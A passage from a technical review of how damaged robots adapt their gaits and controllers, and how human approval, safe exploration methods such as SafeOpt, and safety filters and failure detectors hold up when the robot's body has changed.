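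The physical evidence is weaker. Deng and colleagues recorded the real hand 210 times across three controllers, but did not measure contact force, drops or task success. The adaptive controller turned the cube at 25 degrees a second during the faults and the healthy policy at 17, but their speeds beforehand were 29 and 20. The adaptive controller slowed by 13% and the healthy policy by 17%, so most of the difference between them existed before the faults.

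The hand's controller consists of the healthy policy, with its weights frozen, and a second policy that adds corrections. These corrections can completely override the healthy policy, which engineers have already tested. If μ is the healthy policy's command to a joint and r is a positive correction, both on a scale from −1 to 1, the combined command is μ + r(1 − μ), which approaches 1 as r approaches 1, whatever the value of μ.

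### What would a person approve?

These systems change in different ways after damage, and the kind of change determines what a person could approve.

The simplest case is choosing a stored behaviour, as the robot of Turrisi and colleagues does. It could send an operator a message such as "left hind leg failed, switching to the controller for that fault". As with a contingency plan, the operator can check the diagnosis and engineers can test the response in advance. But a detector with four categories has to put every fault into one of them, even one that nobody foresaw. Approving a controller also permits a wider range of behaviour than approving a fixed gait from a repertoire, because the controller keeps reacting to the ground and to recent movements.

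A change in memory contents is much harder to approve. This kind of change, called in-context adaptation, updates the policy's record of recent events while its trained weights stay the same. Rapid Motor Adaptation and LocoFormer work this way, as do the controllers of Gravina and colleagues and Deng and colleagues. LocoFormer takes in a new observation 50 times a second, and any of them may slightly alter what the robot does next, so there is no discrete update to review. A person could not read the memory anyway, because it consists of internal network values. Liu and colleagues found that these values start out similar for four different humanoids and form separate clusters within five seconds. An engineer might use such clusters to notice that the policy is responding to a changed body, but the clusters would not show how the robot was about to move.

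Waiting for approval can undo the adaptation. Suppose LocoFormer has found a three-legged gait and the robot stands still while an operator decides whether to approve it. After about 18 seconds, the memory contains only standing. If the operator takes two minutes, the robot will probably have to work out the approved gait again, and it may tip forwards as it did the first time. Engineers could save the memory and restore it afterwards, but the saved copy would then be a retained change.

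Some designs give the operator more information. Zhong and colleagues' fault probabilities refer to named joints. Nguyen and colleagues' SplitAdapter estimates the weight of a humanoid's load separately from changes in the robot itself. With a 6 kg load, outside its training range, the robot completed 93.3% of its tasks, compared with 60% when a single estimate covered both. An operator who knows what the robot is carrying could compare the estimated weight with the real one, but confirming the estimate would not amount to approving the movements that follow from it.

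Changing the weights can produce a discrete update, so engineers can keep a copy of the old weights, test the new ones and go back if something is wrong. They can't tell from the weights what the robot will do, so in practice they would be approving a set of test results. Those tests should cover old skills as well as new ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an update can improve overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. They also find that recent systems tend to put changes into small add-on modules and leave the main weights alone, which makes the changes easier to reverse.

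But weight changes can be temporary. Nagabandi and colleagues' model calculates each adjustment from the same trained weights, using only the latest data. The adjusted weights are out of date almost immediately, so a person would have as little time to review them as to review LocoFormer's memory.

Finally, a robot can revise its model of its own body. Nguyen and colleagues describe a legged robot with 12 joints that learned such a model from a single onboard camera. By comparing the model's predictions with what the camera records, the robot can detect damage and change how it moves. If the revised model shows the left rear leg as 12 cm shorter, a person can check that with a tape measure. If the model is a neural network that only predicts movements, an engineer has to test its predictions instead. The check deserves some care because other parts of the system rely on the model. Simulations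 of new gaits will be inaccurate if the body model is wrong, so one mistaken approval could make many later tests misleading.

### Should sign-off apply only to retained changes?

If nobody can review changes in memory, one could argue that only lasting changes need approval. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues offers a basis for this view. It separates a fast control loop, which runs over milliseconds to seconds, from a slow loop that makes lasting updates over hours to months. The robot's policy, stored skills and body model stay fixed during the fast loop. The survey counts a change as self-evolution only if it persists.

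The proposal has much in its favour. A lasting update is a discrete change that engineers can test, date and reverse. Waiting for approval usually does little harm, because the robot can keep using the old version. A mistake in a lasting update also recurs every time the robot uses that update. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each update pass a series of checks, including a size limit and a simulation test, while people keep the power to pause the process or restore an earlier version.

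On this view, LocoFormer's recovery from a locked knee is ordinary control, because the robot still has the weights that engineers approved before deployment. Nobody requires sign-off when a walking robot steps sideways to recover from a push, so it may seem arbitrary to require it when the disturbance comes from inside the robot.

A transient change can still injure someone. The Go2 tipped forwards before it found its balance on three legs. If a 68 kg robot did the same on a walkway, it could break the leg of a person standing in front of it. Its policy's weights would not have changed, and the fall would be gone from its memory within 18 seconds, but restoring an earlier version of the software would not undo the injury. The danger of a change depends more on the robot's mass and speed and on who is nearby than on how long the change lasts in the software. A retained change may be as harmless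 as a one-degree correction to a joint sensor.

Transient changes can also have lasting effects. As long as the knee stays locked, LocoFormer keeps receiving observations that reflect the fault, so the robot could limp through a whole shift, with its other joints carrying the extra load, without storing anything permanently. A rule that covered only retained changes would not require human approval for this.

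Approving the weights before deployment is not enough either. Tests show engineers how the policy handles the faults they have tried, but in-context adaptation is most useful for faults they have not. Liu and colleagues learned what their policy would do with a locked knee by locking one. Zhong and colleagues' robot kept its balance fairly well with the kinds of faults it had trained for, but noticeably less well with a locked joint and a high table. Someone who approved that policy based on its results with weakened joints would have overestimated how well it performed.

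For transient changes, it makes more sense to ask the operator whether the robot may keep moving than whether a particular change is acceptable. An operator can answer the first question by looking at the floor around the robot, without understanding the robot's memory. The fault estimates in *FT-WBC* could trigger this question, since they flag a particular joint almost immediately. The robotic hand's controller compensates for faults without identifying them, so its designers would need to add a separate monitor to trigger the question.

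## Unsafe trials during the search for a new behaviour

A robot that looks for a new gait by trial and error has to test candidate gaits on its own damaged body, and some of those tests will go badly. A trial is unsafe if it breaks a stated safety limit, such as a maximum contact force, even if nobody is hurt and no part fails. If the only stated limit concerns the feet, straining a gearbox does not make a trial unsafe.

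### How a trial can add to the damage

Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, expect trial and error to damage robots further. A search that rewards only speed pushes the machine towards its mechanical limits. An intact robot's fastest gaits also tend to depend heavily on particular limbs, so they can change radically when one of those limbs fails. If a crawling humanoid pulls itself forward by landing on a bent elbow, and that elbow then locks straight, the same motor commands drive the hand into the floor and the shoulder takes the shock. The simulator would have recorded only a mild contact force for this movement, because the simulated elbow could bend.

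Falls are a danger during such a search. In simulations for *SafeFall* (2025), a policy trained to protect a falling humanoid cut the peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with a policy that kept trying to walk, but the torque at one joint still reached 2.47 times its design maximum. The iCub, the humanoid that Papaspyros and colleagues had in mind, costs about €250,000. A fall could also worsen an existing fault so much that the robot can no longer work around it.

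### A limit on contact force

The safety-aware version of Intelligent Trial and Error stores information about safety in the repertoire as well as speed. For the iCub, the simulator sorts crawling behaviours by the share of time each arm and leg spends on the ground and by the sum of the contact forces. The resulting map holds about 1,500 behaviours. After damage, one Gaussian process predicts the speed of each behaviour and a second predicts its margin below the force limit. The robot then tries the behaviour with the highest expected constrained improvement:

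ECI(x) = EI(x) × ∏ᵢ p(cᵢ(x) ≥ 0)

EI(x), the expected improvement, is the average amount by which behaviour x would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. cᵢ(x) is the margin that x leaves to the i-th safety limit, so p(cᵢ(x) ≥ 0) is the estimated probability that x respects that limit. ∏ denotes the product of these probabilities. With a single limit, the formula is the expected gain in speed times the chance of staying within the limit.

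The formula lowers the scores of risky behaviours but doesn't forbid them. Suppose behaviour A has an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s and a 30% chance of staying within the limit, which gives a score of 0.030. Behaviour B has an expected improvement of only 0.02 m/s but a 95% chance of staying within the limit, which gives 0.019. The robot tries A, although A has a 70% chance of breaking the limit.

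Papaspyros and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated iCub that had to crawl as fast as possible: the original method, the constrained one, and a multi-objective method that treats high speed and low contact force as separate goals. They used four separately computed maps and ran each method 20 times, with 30 trials per run.

| Damage | Original: median unsafe trials of 30 | Multi-objective | Constrained |
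|---|---|---|---|
| Locked shoulder | about 29 | over 22 | under 10 |
| Locked hip | about 29 | over 22 | under 10 |
| Locked shoulder and angled elbow | about 29 | over 22 | 14 |
| All three faults together | about 29 | over 22 | under 10 |

The constrained method also found faster behaviours within the limit than the other two, although the difference was not statistically significant for the locked shoulder with an angled elbow. The best behaviours the original method found were unsafe, so an operator who approved one for its speed would have approved a gait that broke the force limit.

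The counts of unsafe trials depend on the force limit. The team based that limit on preliminary runs that related contact force to fast crawling, not on measurements of what an iCub can withstand, so the 29 unsafe trials would not necessarily have broken a robot. Because the limit applies to the sum of the forces, it could also miss a single hard blow to one hand.

The constrained method still broke the limit in many trials because methods of its kind tolerate failures during the search. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constrained optimisation, in which only the final solution has to respect the limits, from safe optimisation, in which every trial has to. Some methods fall in between and allow a fixed number of failures. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) objects that constrained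 methods treat failures as harmless. That is reasonable when a failed trial only wastes time, but not when it breaks a shoulder.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, restricts the search to candidates that are safe with high probability. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several safety limits and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone.

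1. Engineers supply a starting set of controller settings that they know to be safe.
2. The robot tests one of these settings and measures its performance and its margin to each limit.
3. A Gaussian process uses the measurements to calculate a cautious lower bound on each margin.
4. The safe set grows to include nearby settings whose margins cannot have fallen below zero.
5. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set further, the robot tests the one it is most uncertain about, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

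In step 4, a new setting a′ joins the safe set if, for every limit, the set already contains a setting a for which

l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

Here l(a) is the lower bound on the margin at a, ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between the two settings, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Suppose a tested gait stays at least 40 newtons below the force limit, and the force can change by at most 100 newtons for each unit of change in the settings. Every gait within 0.4 units of the tested one counts as safe. If a test near the edge of that region shows a margin of at least 20 newtons, every gait within 0.2 units of that test also counts as safe.

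Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a search stays within every limit. With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of searches would contain no unsafe trial. The method also eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach from the starting set.

The proof requires the lower bounds to be valid, and in practice they often are not. Each bound has the form μ − βσ, where μ is the predicted margin, σ its uncertainty and β the degree of caution. To calculate a valid β, engineers need an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) find no reliable way to obtain that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Every earlier implementation they know of sets β by a rule of thumb, usually to 2,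 and so loses the guarantee.

In the numerical experiments in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), setting the norm limit too low led to significant safety violations. According to the paper, if the limit is very high, the search can get stuck because no new candidate qualifies as safe. Engineers also cannot find a good value by experiment where failures are unacceptable, because the tuning runs would have to be safe too.

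Researchers have tried to remove this weakness. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a way to estimate the norm from the data during the search. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm and base safety on L and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics or a detailed simulation. But L is also uncertain for a damaged robot. A small change in timing may alter the foot forces only slightly when the robot stands on six legs, but tip it over when it stands on three badly placed ones, so a value of L calculated for the intact body could be much too low.

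### A starting set for a damaged robot

Papaspyros and colleagues considered SafeOpt for damage recovery, but pointed out that it needs a starting set of safe settings, which is hard to supply when nobody knows what the damage is. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest taking these settings from a simulation or from knowledge of the machine. That is sensible for an undamaged drone, but after an unknown fault, both the simulation and the engineers' knowledge are based on the robot as it was before the damage.

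Later methods relax other restrictions but still need some settings that are safe from the start. SafeOpt can only explore safe settings connected to the starting set, so it would miss a good three-legged gait if every path to it led through gaits that tip the robot over. GoSafe, a method by Baumann and colleagues, can reach safe settings that aren't connected to the starting set, because it monitors the robot during a trial and switches to a backup controller before the robot breaks a limit. The team tested it on a physical pendulum with a motor at its base. GoSafe learns which backups work, and from which states, by starting with settings that are already safe.

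*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no resets between trials, which would suit a robot that nobody can carry back to its starting position. The method plans only movements that return to a known safe set under every model of the robot that fits the data. Its guarantee likewise does not cover safe behaviours disconnected from the ones it starts with. Two other recent methods, from *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), also start with a set of safe settings.

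*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the starting set with a slow, conservative policy. The robot explores until the harm so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come, reaches a fixed budget, and then switches to the conservative policy. Wendl and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on hardware. Their proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe under every plausible model of the robot. If those models include the loss of any leg and the seizure of any joint, perhaps no walking policy is safe under all of them.

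A damaged robot has a few possible starting points for its search. If it has reached a safe state, it could begin with very small movements and gradually enlarge them, though this would take many trials. It also has some data about its old gait, because it was using that gait when its speed dropped. If the old gait still respects every limit, the search can begin there, as it might for Kim's robot with a locked leg, which still walked fairly well. If the old gait threw the robot onto its side, the search can't start from it.

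An operator could supply the missing knowledge. Someone who can see that a robot is lying on a flat floor, with its left front leg torn off and nobody nearby, can probably judge whether a slow push with one hind leg is harmless. Approving the push would matter more than it appears to, because the safety of every later trial would depend on it.

### Checking the result after nine trials

Another approach lets the search run freely and then rejects results that strain the body. *Nine Trials to Recover* examines this with simulated soft robots, each built from a 5 × 5 grid of rigid, flexible and actuated blocks. The damage freezes 20% of a robot's actuators in their neutral position. The robot gets nine trials to find a new rhythm for the remaining actuators. The first three trials change the old rhythm by small, medium and large random amounts, and a Gaussian process selects the other six.

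Each of the 75 bodies in the main test faced two patterns of damage, and its score was the smaller of the two improvements. By this measure, 69 bodies improved after the search, and the average gain was about half a metre, or five block widths. The benchmark also measures strain, taken as the 99th percentile of how far the edges of the blocks stretch or compress. Strain rose by 0.0031 on average, about 1.25% of its level under the impaired gait. It rose in 50 of the 69 bodies that improved.

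A stricter rule selected the best gait that caused no more strain than the impaired gait, or kept the impaired gait if no such gait was better. The average gain fell to 48.7% of the original, and only 39 of the 75 bodies improved under both patterns of damage. That is a large loss for avoiding an average rise in strain of about 1%. The rule may still be worth having for a robot with a cracked part, but strain in this benchmark is purely geometric and does not show whether any material was close to failing.

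The rule governs which gait the robot keeps. It does not make the trials safe, because the robot had already carried out all nine before the rule applied. Across all the cases, 656 of the 1,350 gaits tried, almost half, caused more strain than the impaired gait. A person who reviewed only the final choice would also be too late to prevent those trials.

### How the risk adds up

A small risk per trial can become substantial over a whole search. If each trial has a probability p of being unsafe and the trials are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe trial in n is

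1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is about 7.7% over eight trials and about 26% over thirty. Eight was the median number of trials for the physical hexapod of Cully and colleagues, and thirty is the length of each iCub run. To keep the total risk of a thirty-trial search below 1%, the risk per trial would have to be no more than about 0.03%, or one in 3,000. An owner of 50 robots that each run one eight-trial search a year, at 1% risk per trial, should expect about four searches a year to include an unsafe trial.

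Trials are not independent. The robot learns from a bad trial and tends to avoid similar gaits, which lowers the risk of later trials, but a fall that bends a joint raises that risk. If the average risk per trial is 1%, the total risk for eight trials is at most 8%, even though the trials are dependent. But an estimate of 1% made before the search may no longer hold after the first fall.

It is hard to show that the risk of an unsafe trial is below even 1%. To be 95% confident of this, engineers would need about 300 independent trials on robots with the same kind of damage, none of them unsafe. They might manage this in simulation for common faults. For an unexpected fault in the field, the risk estimate shown to an operator would come from a model of the robot, not from a record of trials.

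SafeOpt's δ covers the whole search, so it is more useful for sign-off than a risk per trial. With a risk per trial, the operator also needs to know how many trials the robot may make to work out the total risk. A robot that never stops learning, such as the reset-free hexapod, has no fixed number of trials, so someone would have to set a period or a number of moves after which the approval expires.

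### Load on the surviving parts

A search with no unsafe trials can still end in a gait that slowly wears the robot out. When a four-legged robot loses the use of a leg, the other three must carry its weight. For the 68 kg robot of Gravina and colleagues, the average load while standing would rise from 17 kg per leg to almost 23 kg. For a single failed leg, Turrisi and colleagues reward the policy for moving the robot's centre of mass towards the area between the healthy legs, which improves balance but puts more weight on those legs. Gravina and colleagues penalise torque and energy use across the whole body, but their reward has no separate term for the load on any single motor.

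A policy that estimates the condition of each joint might spare the weak ones. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained such policies in simulation. A network estimates each joint's health from 0 to 1, and the policy uses the estimates. On flat ground, a simulated two-legged robot with weakened joints scored an average of 52.1 with this method, compared with 16.9 with a policy trained on the same faults without health estimates.

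These scores measure how well the robot performs its task. Zhang and colleagues report no torque, temperature or wear for the failing joints, so their results do not show whether the policy protects those joints. The simulated fault makes this harder to judge because it multiplies every command to a joint by that joint's health. At a health of 0.5, a command of 0.8 becomes 0.4 even if the policy does nothing to spare the joint. If the policy raises the command to 1.0 to compensate, it drives the failing motor harder, but the joint still moves less than a healthy one would. Health also measures a joint's strength, not its risk of damage, so a motor about to overheat may still deliver full torque and score 1.

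Work on motor heat provides better evidence of reduced load, though the robots were undamaged. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a second policy that corrects the first according to motor temperature. A physical four-legged robot carrying 3 kg walked for over 13 minutes with both policies, but with the first alone, a motor overheated in about five.

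Reducing the load on one motor can increase the load on others. A policy tested in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced heating in the joints that had run hottest, but raised the torque in the others. The sum of squared torques, which is closely related to motor heat, was about 1.2 times that of the manufacturer's controller. An intact robot may have enough spare capacity for this, but after damage, the joints that take over the load may already be compensating for a missing leg.

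Heat also builds up too slowly for a short trial to reveal overheating. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured how long a Unitree Go2 could walk at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load. The robot overheated after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy. With their own policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran down, and the hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. Each trial in the hexapod experiments lasted about eight seconds, so a gait that would overheat a motor after 19 minutes could easily have passed.

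The reward used to train Ségas and colleagues' policy includes the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. This forecast depends on torque and joint speed, so it responds within a single step cycle. The policy itself receives no temperature readings. A damaged robot could make the same calculation during each trial and treat a forecast above the shutdown threshold as a limit violation. It could also cap the torque on joints that may be damaged. *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) describes a cap of 12 newton-metres per motor, chosen partly to keep the robot's detachable joints from separating under load. To set a cap for a cracked joint, someone would first have to know about the crack and decide how much load the joint could still bear.

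## Safety limits and monitors built for the undamaged body

Engineers often add a separate layer of software that blocks dangerous commands, whatever policy produces them. They normally design this layer for the intact robot, so when a damaged robot tries new gaits, the layer may let through commands that the robot can no longer carry out safely.

### Safe regions and safety filters

A robot can be in an unsafe state without having broken any safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A state is safe only if the robot can still avoid failure from it, given what its body can do. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the largest safe region, the viability kernel, as all the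 states from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for all time. Once outside the kernel, a robot will eventually fail whatever it does.

The safe region depends on both the rules, such as "do not touch the wall", and the body. Damage doesn't change the rules, but it usually shrinks the region.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces those that would leave the safe region. Many filters describe the region with a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter picks the action u that is closest to the policy's proposal and satisfies

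ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the region but not at all at the edge.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the filter again, because the filter's guarantee holds for any controller. This is useful for a robot that invents its own gaits, but damage also changes the robot's body. They warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from that model.

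### Braking distance after damage

Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m

The filter lets it keep its speed until the wall is 0.5 m away and then commands full braking. Now suppose that damage halves the braking to 2 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to 1.0 m, but if nobody updates the filter, it still waits until the wall is 0.5 m away. The robot hits the wall at

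√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5) = √2 ≈ 1.4 m/s

The filter has worked as designed. Its barrier function is h = d − v²/(2 × 4), where d is the distance to the wall, so it classifies the robot as safe until d falls to 0.5 m, although the robot left its true safe region at 1.0 m. Once braking starts, h turns negative and the filter can detect the problem, but it is already commanding full braking and can't do anything more.

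If damage leaves a fraction k of the original braking, the robot hits the wall at v√(1 − k), where v is its original speed. Even with a 10% loss of braking, it hits at 0.63 m/s, almost a third of that speed.

Engineers can allow for some loss in advance by making the filter brake earlier. A filter that assumed 2 m/s² from the start would protect the robot in this example, but it would also limit the intact robot to 1.4 m/s at half a metre from any obstacle. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, make the filter more cautious by adding a term to its condition. They prove that the robot stays in the original region as long as the error in its actuators' output remains below a threshold. Above the threshold, they can guarantee only that it stays in a larger region, which could extend past the wall. With the simplest choice of functions, the extra margin grows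 with the square of the excess error. They also prove that such a filter exists wherever an ordinary one does, but that proof assumes actuators without limits, and damage often lowers actuator limits.

A filter may also be least tolerant of a changed body when the robot depends on it. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examines the gain and phase margins of a system with one model-based filter. These margins measure how far the strength and timing of the system's responses can depart from the model before it becomes unstable. Well inside the safe region, the filter did not intervene and the system kept its normal margins, but near the edge, where the filter was active, the system lost both margins completely. A motor that has become slightly weak or slow could then make the system unstable.

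Sometimes no available command satisfies the safety condition. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) presents a way to distinguish this situation from a failure of the numerical solver. That would help an operator know whether the robot cannot brake hard enough or its software has crashed. But the calculation uses the actuator limits that engineers entered. In the example, the result would be that full braking is enough, because the entered limit is 4 m/s² and the robot can now brake at only 2 m/s².

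### Backup controllers, trained limits and failure detectors

A backup controller is a simpler, better-tested controller that takes over when the main one is about to cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

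Such a system can wait until the last moment because it has a good model of how hard the aircraft can pull up. If damage halved that ability, the system would act too late for the same reason as the braking filter. Damage can also make a backup controller dangerous. A four-legged robot's backup might be to bend all its legs slowly until its belly rests on the floor, but with a front leg missing, the same movement could pitch it onto its head. Recovery methods need both an effective controller and a state from which recovery is possible, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, notes, and damage can take away either one.

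In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers build the limits into training. The program receives a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for each violation, such as a collision. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost does not exceed a limit. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a limit can still permit individual violations. For example, a policy that causes ten collisions in one run out of a thousand, and none in the rest, meets a limit of 0.01 collisions per run.

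Massiani and colleagues study a related practice, subtracting a large penalty from the reward when the robot fails. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe wherever safety is possible. But the proof assumes fixed dynamics, so it no longer applies once damage changes them, however large the penalty was during training.

Building safety into training can also mean that the deployed robot has no separate check. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Unitree G1 humanoid that was trained with a barrier function and learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a safety filter at run time. If such a robot broke an ankle, engineers would have to add a filter or retrain the policy, because there would be no existing filter in which to correct the stopping distance.

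Failure detectors have a similar weakness, although they rely on data from the old body instead of a model of it. Many use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, score each by how unusual it looked, and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the statistics. Runs from before and after the loss of a leg are not exchangeable, so the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

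After damage, the detector might sound constantly because every limping step looks unusual, or stay silent because its scores never reflected the new danger, such as a stump catching on a cable. Zhou and colleagues add that even a valid calibration of this kind limits only false alarms, so the detector may still miss a failure. A new calibration needs data from the changed robot. They also warn that raising the threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. An operator would be tempted to raise it if a limping robot set off an alarm every minute.

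### How much capability remains

Control theorists have ways to calculate what a machine can still do after an actuator fails. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) deals with actuators that keep producing forces nobody has commanded. One of its examples is the International Space Station, which lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes when a software failure made the thrusters on the Nauka module fire after docking. Most work on fault tolerance considers actuators that lock in place or weaken, but a misfiring thruster can counteract the healthy ones. The paper gives conditions under which the healthy actuators can still bring the system to its target, whatever forces the faulty one produces.

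The effect of losing control of an actuator can depend on which one it is. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) analyses a spacecraft that remains controllable if it loses control of thruster number 4, but can't follow the planned path if it loses control of certain other thrusters. An operator would therefore learn very little from a message that only said "one thruster has failed".

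These calculations can take too long for a damaged robot. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) presents a method that computes in advance the set of all states the intact machine can reach in a given time. After a fault, the method shrinks or inflates this set. The shrunken set contains only states that the damaged machine can certainly reach, so if it includes a safe state, the machine can still get there. A person standing outside the inflated set is safe from a collision, because that set contains every state the machine might reach. The paper demonstrates the method on a model of a ship's steering and two more abstract systems.

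The guarantee holds only if someone knows the most that the range of available commands could have shrunk and the most that the machine's response to them could have changed. In the braking example, a robot that has kept at least half its braking can safely start to brake 1.0 m from the wall. If that limit is wrong and the robot has kept only 40%, it needs 1.25 m and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

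This framing is useful for human approval because an operator can't judge a set of reachable states in a dozen dimensions, but might be able to confirm from a brake test that the robot still has at least half its braking capacity.

### Updating the protection along with the behaviour

The policies described earlier that infer changes from recent movements do not necessarily pass what they learn on to a safety filter. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use the same information to update both. Their system predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum:

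ŝₜ₊₁ = Σ bᵢ gᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The gᵢ are neural networks that learn typical patterns of movement from data before deployment. The weights bᵢ describe the current conditions, and the robot recalculates them from its latest movements. This takes little computing and no retraining. The policy receives the weights as input, so it can adapt too.

If the robot is well clear of any hazard, the filter lets the policy act. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the filter gives each a score:

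score(a) = ν(ŝₜ₊₁) − 2LΓ

ν is the predicted margin to the hazard, and L, as in SafeOpt, is the fastest rate at which that margin can change. Γ is a bound on the prediction error, which the filter keeps adjusting by conformal prediction. The filter chooses among the actions with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the least bad action.

Suppose the predicted margin is 0.30 m and L is 1. If Γ is 0.05 m, the score is 0.20 and the filter accepts the action. A sudden change makes the predictions worse, and Γ might rise to 0.20 m. The same predicted margin then gives a score of −0.10, so the filter rejects the action. The filter therefore becomes more cautious before the robot has identified what changed.

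Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of time in which the robot violates a safety rule:

violation rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed Γ, and ε reflects how often the filter has no safe action to choose. The experiments set δ to 2%. If a safe action is always available, the limit is 2%. If none is available 10% of the time, the limit rises to 11.8%. Severe damage could push ε much higher, and a better filter would not bring it down, because the filter can only choose among actions the robot can still perform.

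The team tested the method on two simulated robots and four tasks, such as reaching a goal among obstacles. In training, gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia each ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The final tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The six comparison methods received the true values, while the adaptive method had to infer them. The adaptive method still balanced few violations with good task performance better than the others did. The filter and its calculations made runs 5% to 45% longer than with the basic algorithm.

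None of these tests involved a broken actuator or a physical robot. If all the training data come from robots with working brakes, a weighted sum of the learned patterns may not be able to represent a brake that grips on one side only. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" where the data cover extreme conditions poorly. The filter usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up over longer predictions. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a robot moving at 2 m/s, those predictions would cover at most 0.4 m, but the robot with weak brakes needs 1.0 m to stop. The margin ν would have to include stopping distance, or the policy would have to slow the robot without the filter's help.

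*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with knowledge that a robot has gained from experience. It presents KnowBody, which connects a vision-language model (an AI model that processes images and text) to a robotic arm. KnowBody keeps a model of the arm's body and a set of rules about what the arm's actions do. Each rule comes with a list of the parts of the body model it depends on.

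Suppose the arm has learned that an object does not move if the fingertip stops more than 1 cm short of it. KnowBody then reduces its estimate of the finger's length by 1 cm. An earlier attempt that seemed to stop 0.5 cm short really stopped 1.5 cm short, so it now belongs with the attempts that stopped more than 1 cm short. The rule drawn from that attempt may be wrong even though the recording of it is still accurate.

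When part of the body model is revised, KnowBody withholds every rule that depends on that part and keeps the others in use. It recalculates each withheld rule from the original recordings and tests it on new interactions. It sets the criteria before the test and counts failed or interrupted attempts, so the robot can't keep retrying until it passes. The revised body model has to pass its own test and takes effect only in the next episode.

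Safety rules could work the same way. The rule "start braking at 0.5 m" depends on a braking strength of 4 m/s², so a robot that revised that figure would withdraw the rule until it had measured its stopping distance again. KnowBody instead keeps its limits on the arm's motion separate from the body model, and learning never changes them. This prevents a mistaken update from loosening the limits, but after damage the arm would still be using limits meant for its undamaged body.

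The published results provide little evidence about the value of withholding rules. KnowBody completed 12 of 16 trials on a physical arm, while the same AI model with a standard interface completed 4 of 16, but Lou and colleagues switched off all updates between trials for that comparison. With updates on, the number of decisions the model needed fell by 29% to 53% between the first and fifth success on each task. Both experiments used an undamaged arm, and neither measured safety.

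### When old safety evidence still counts

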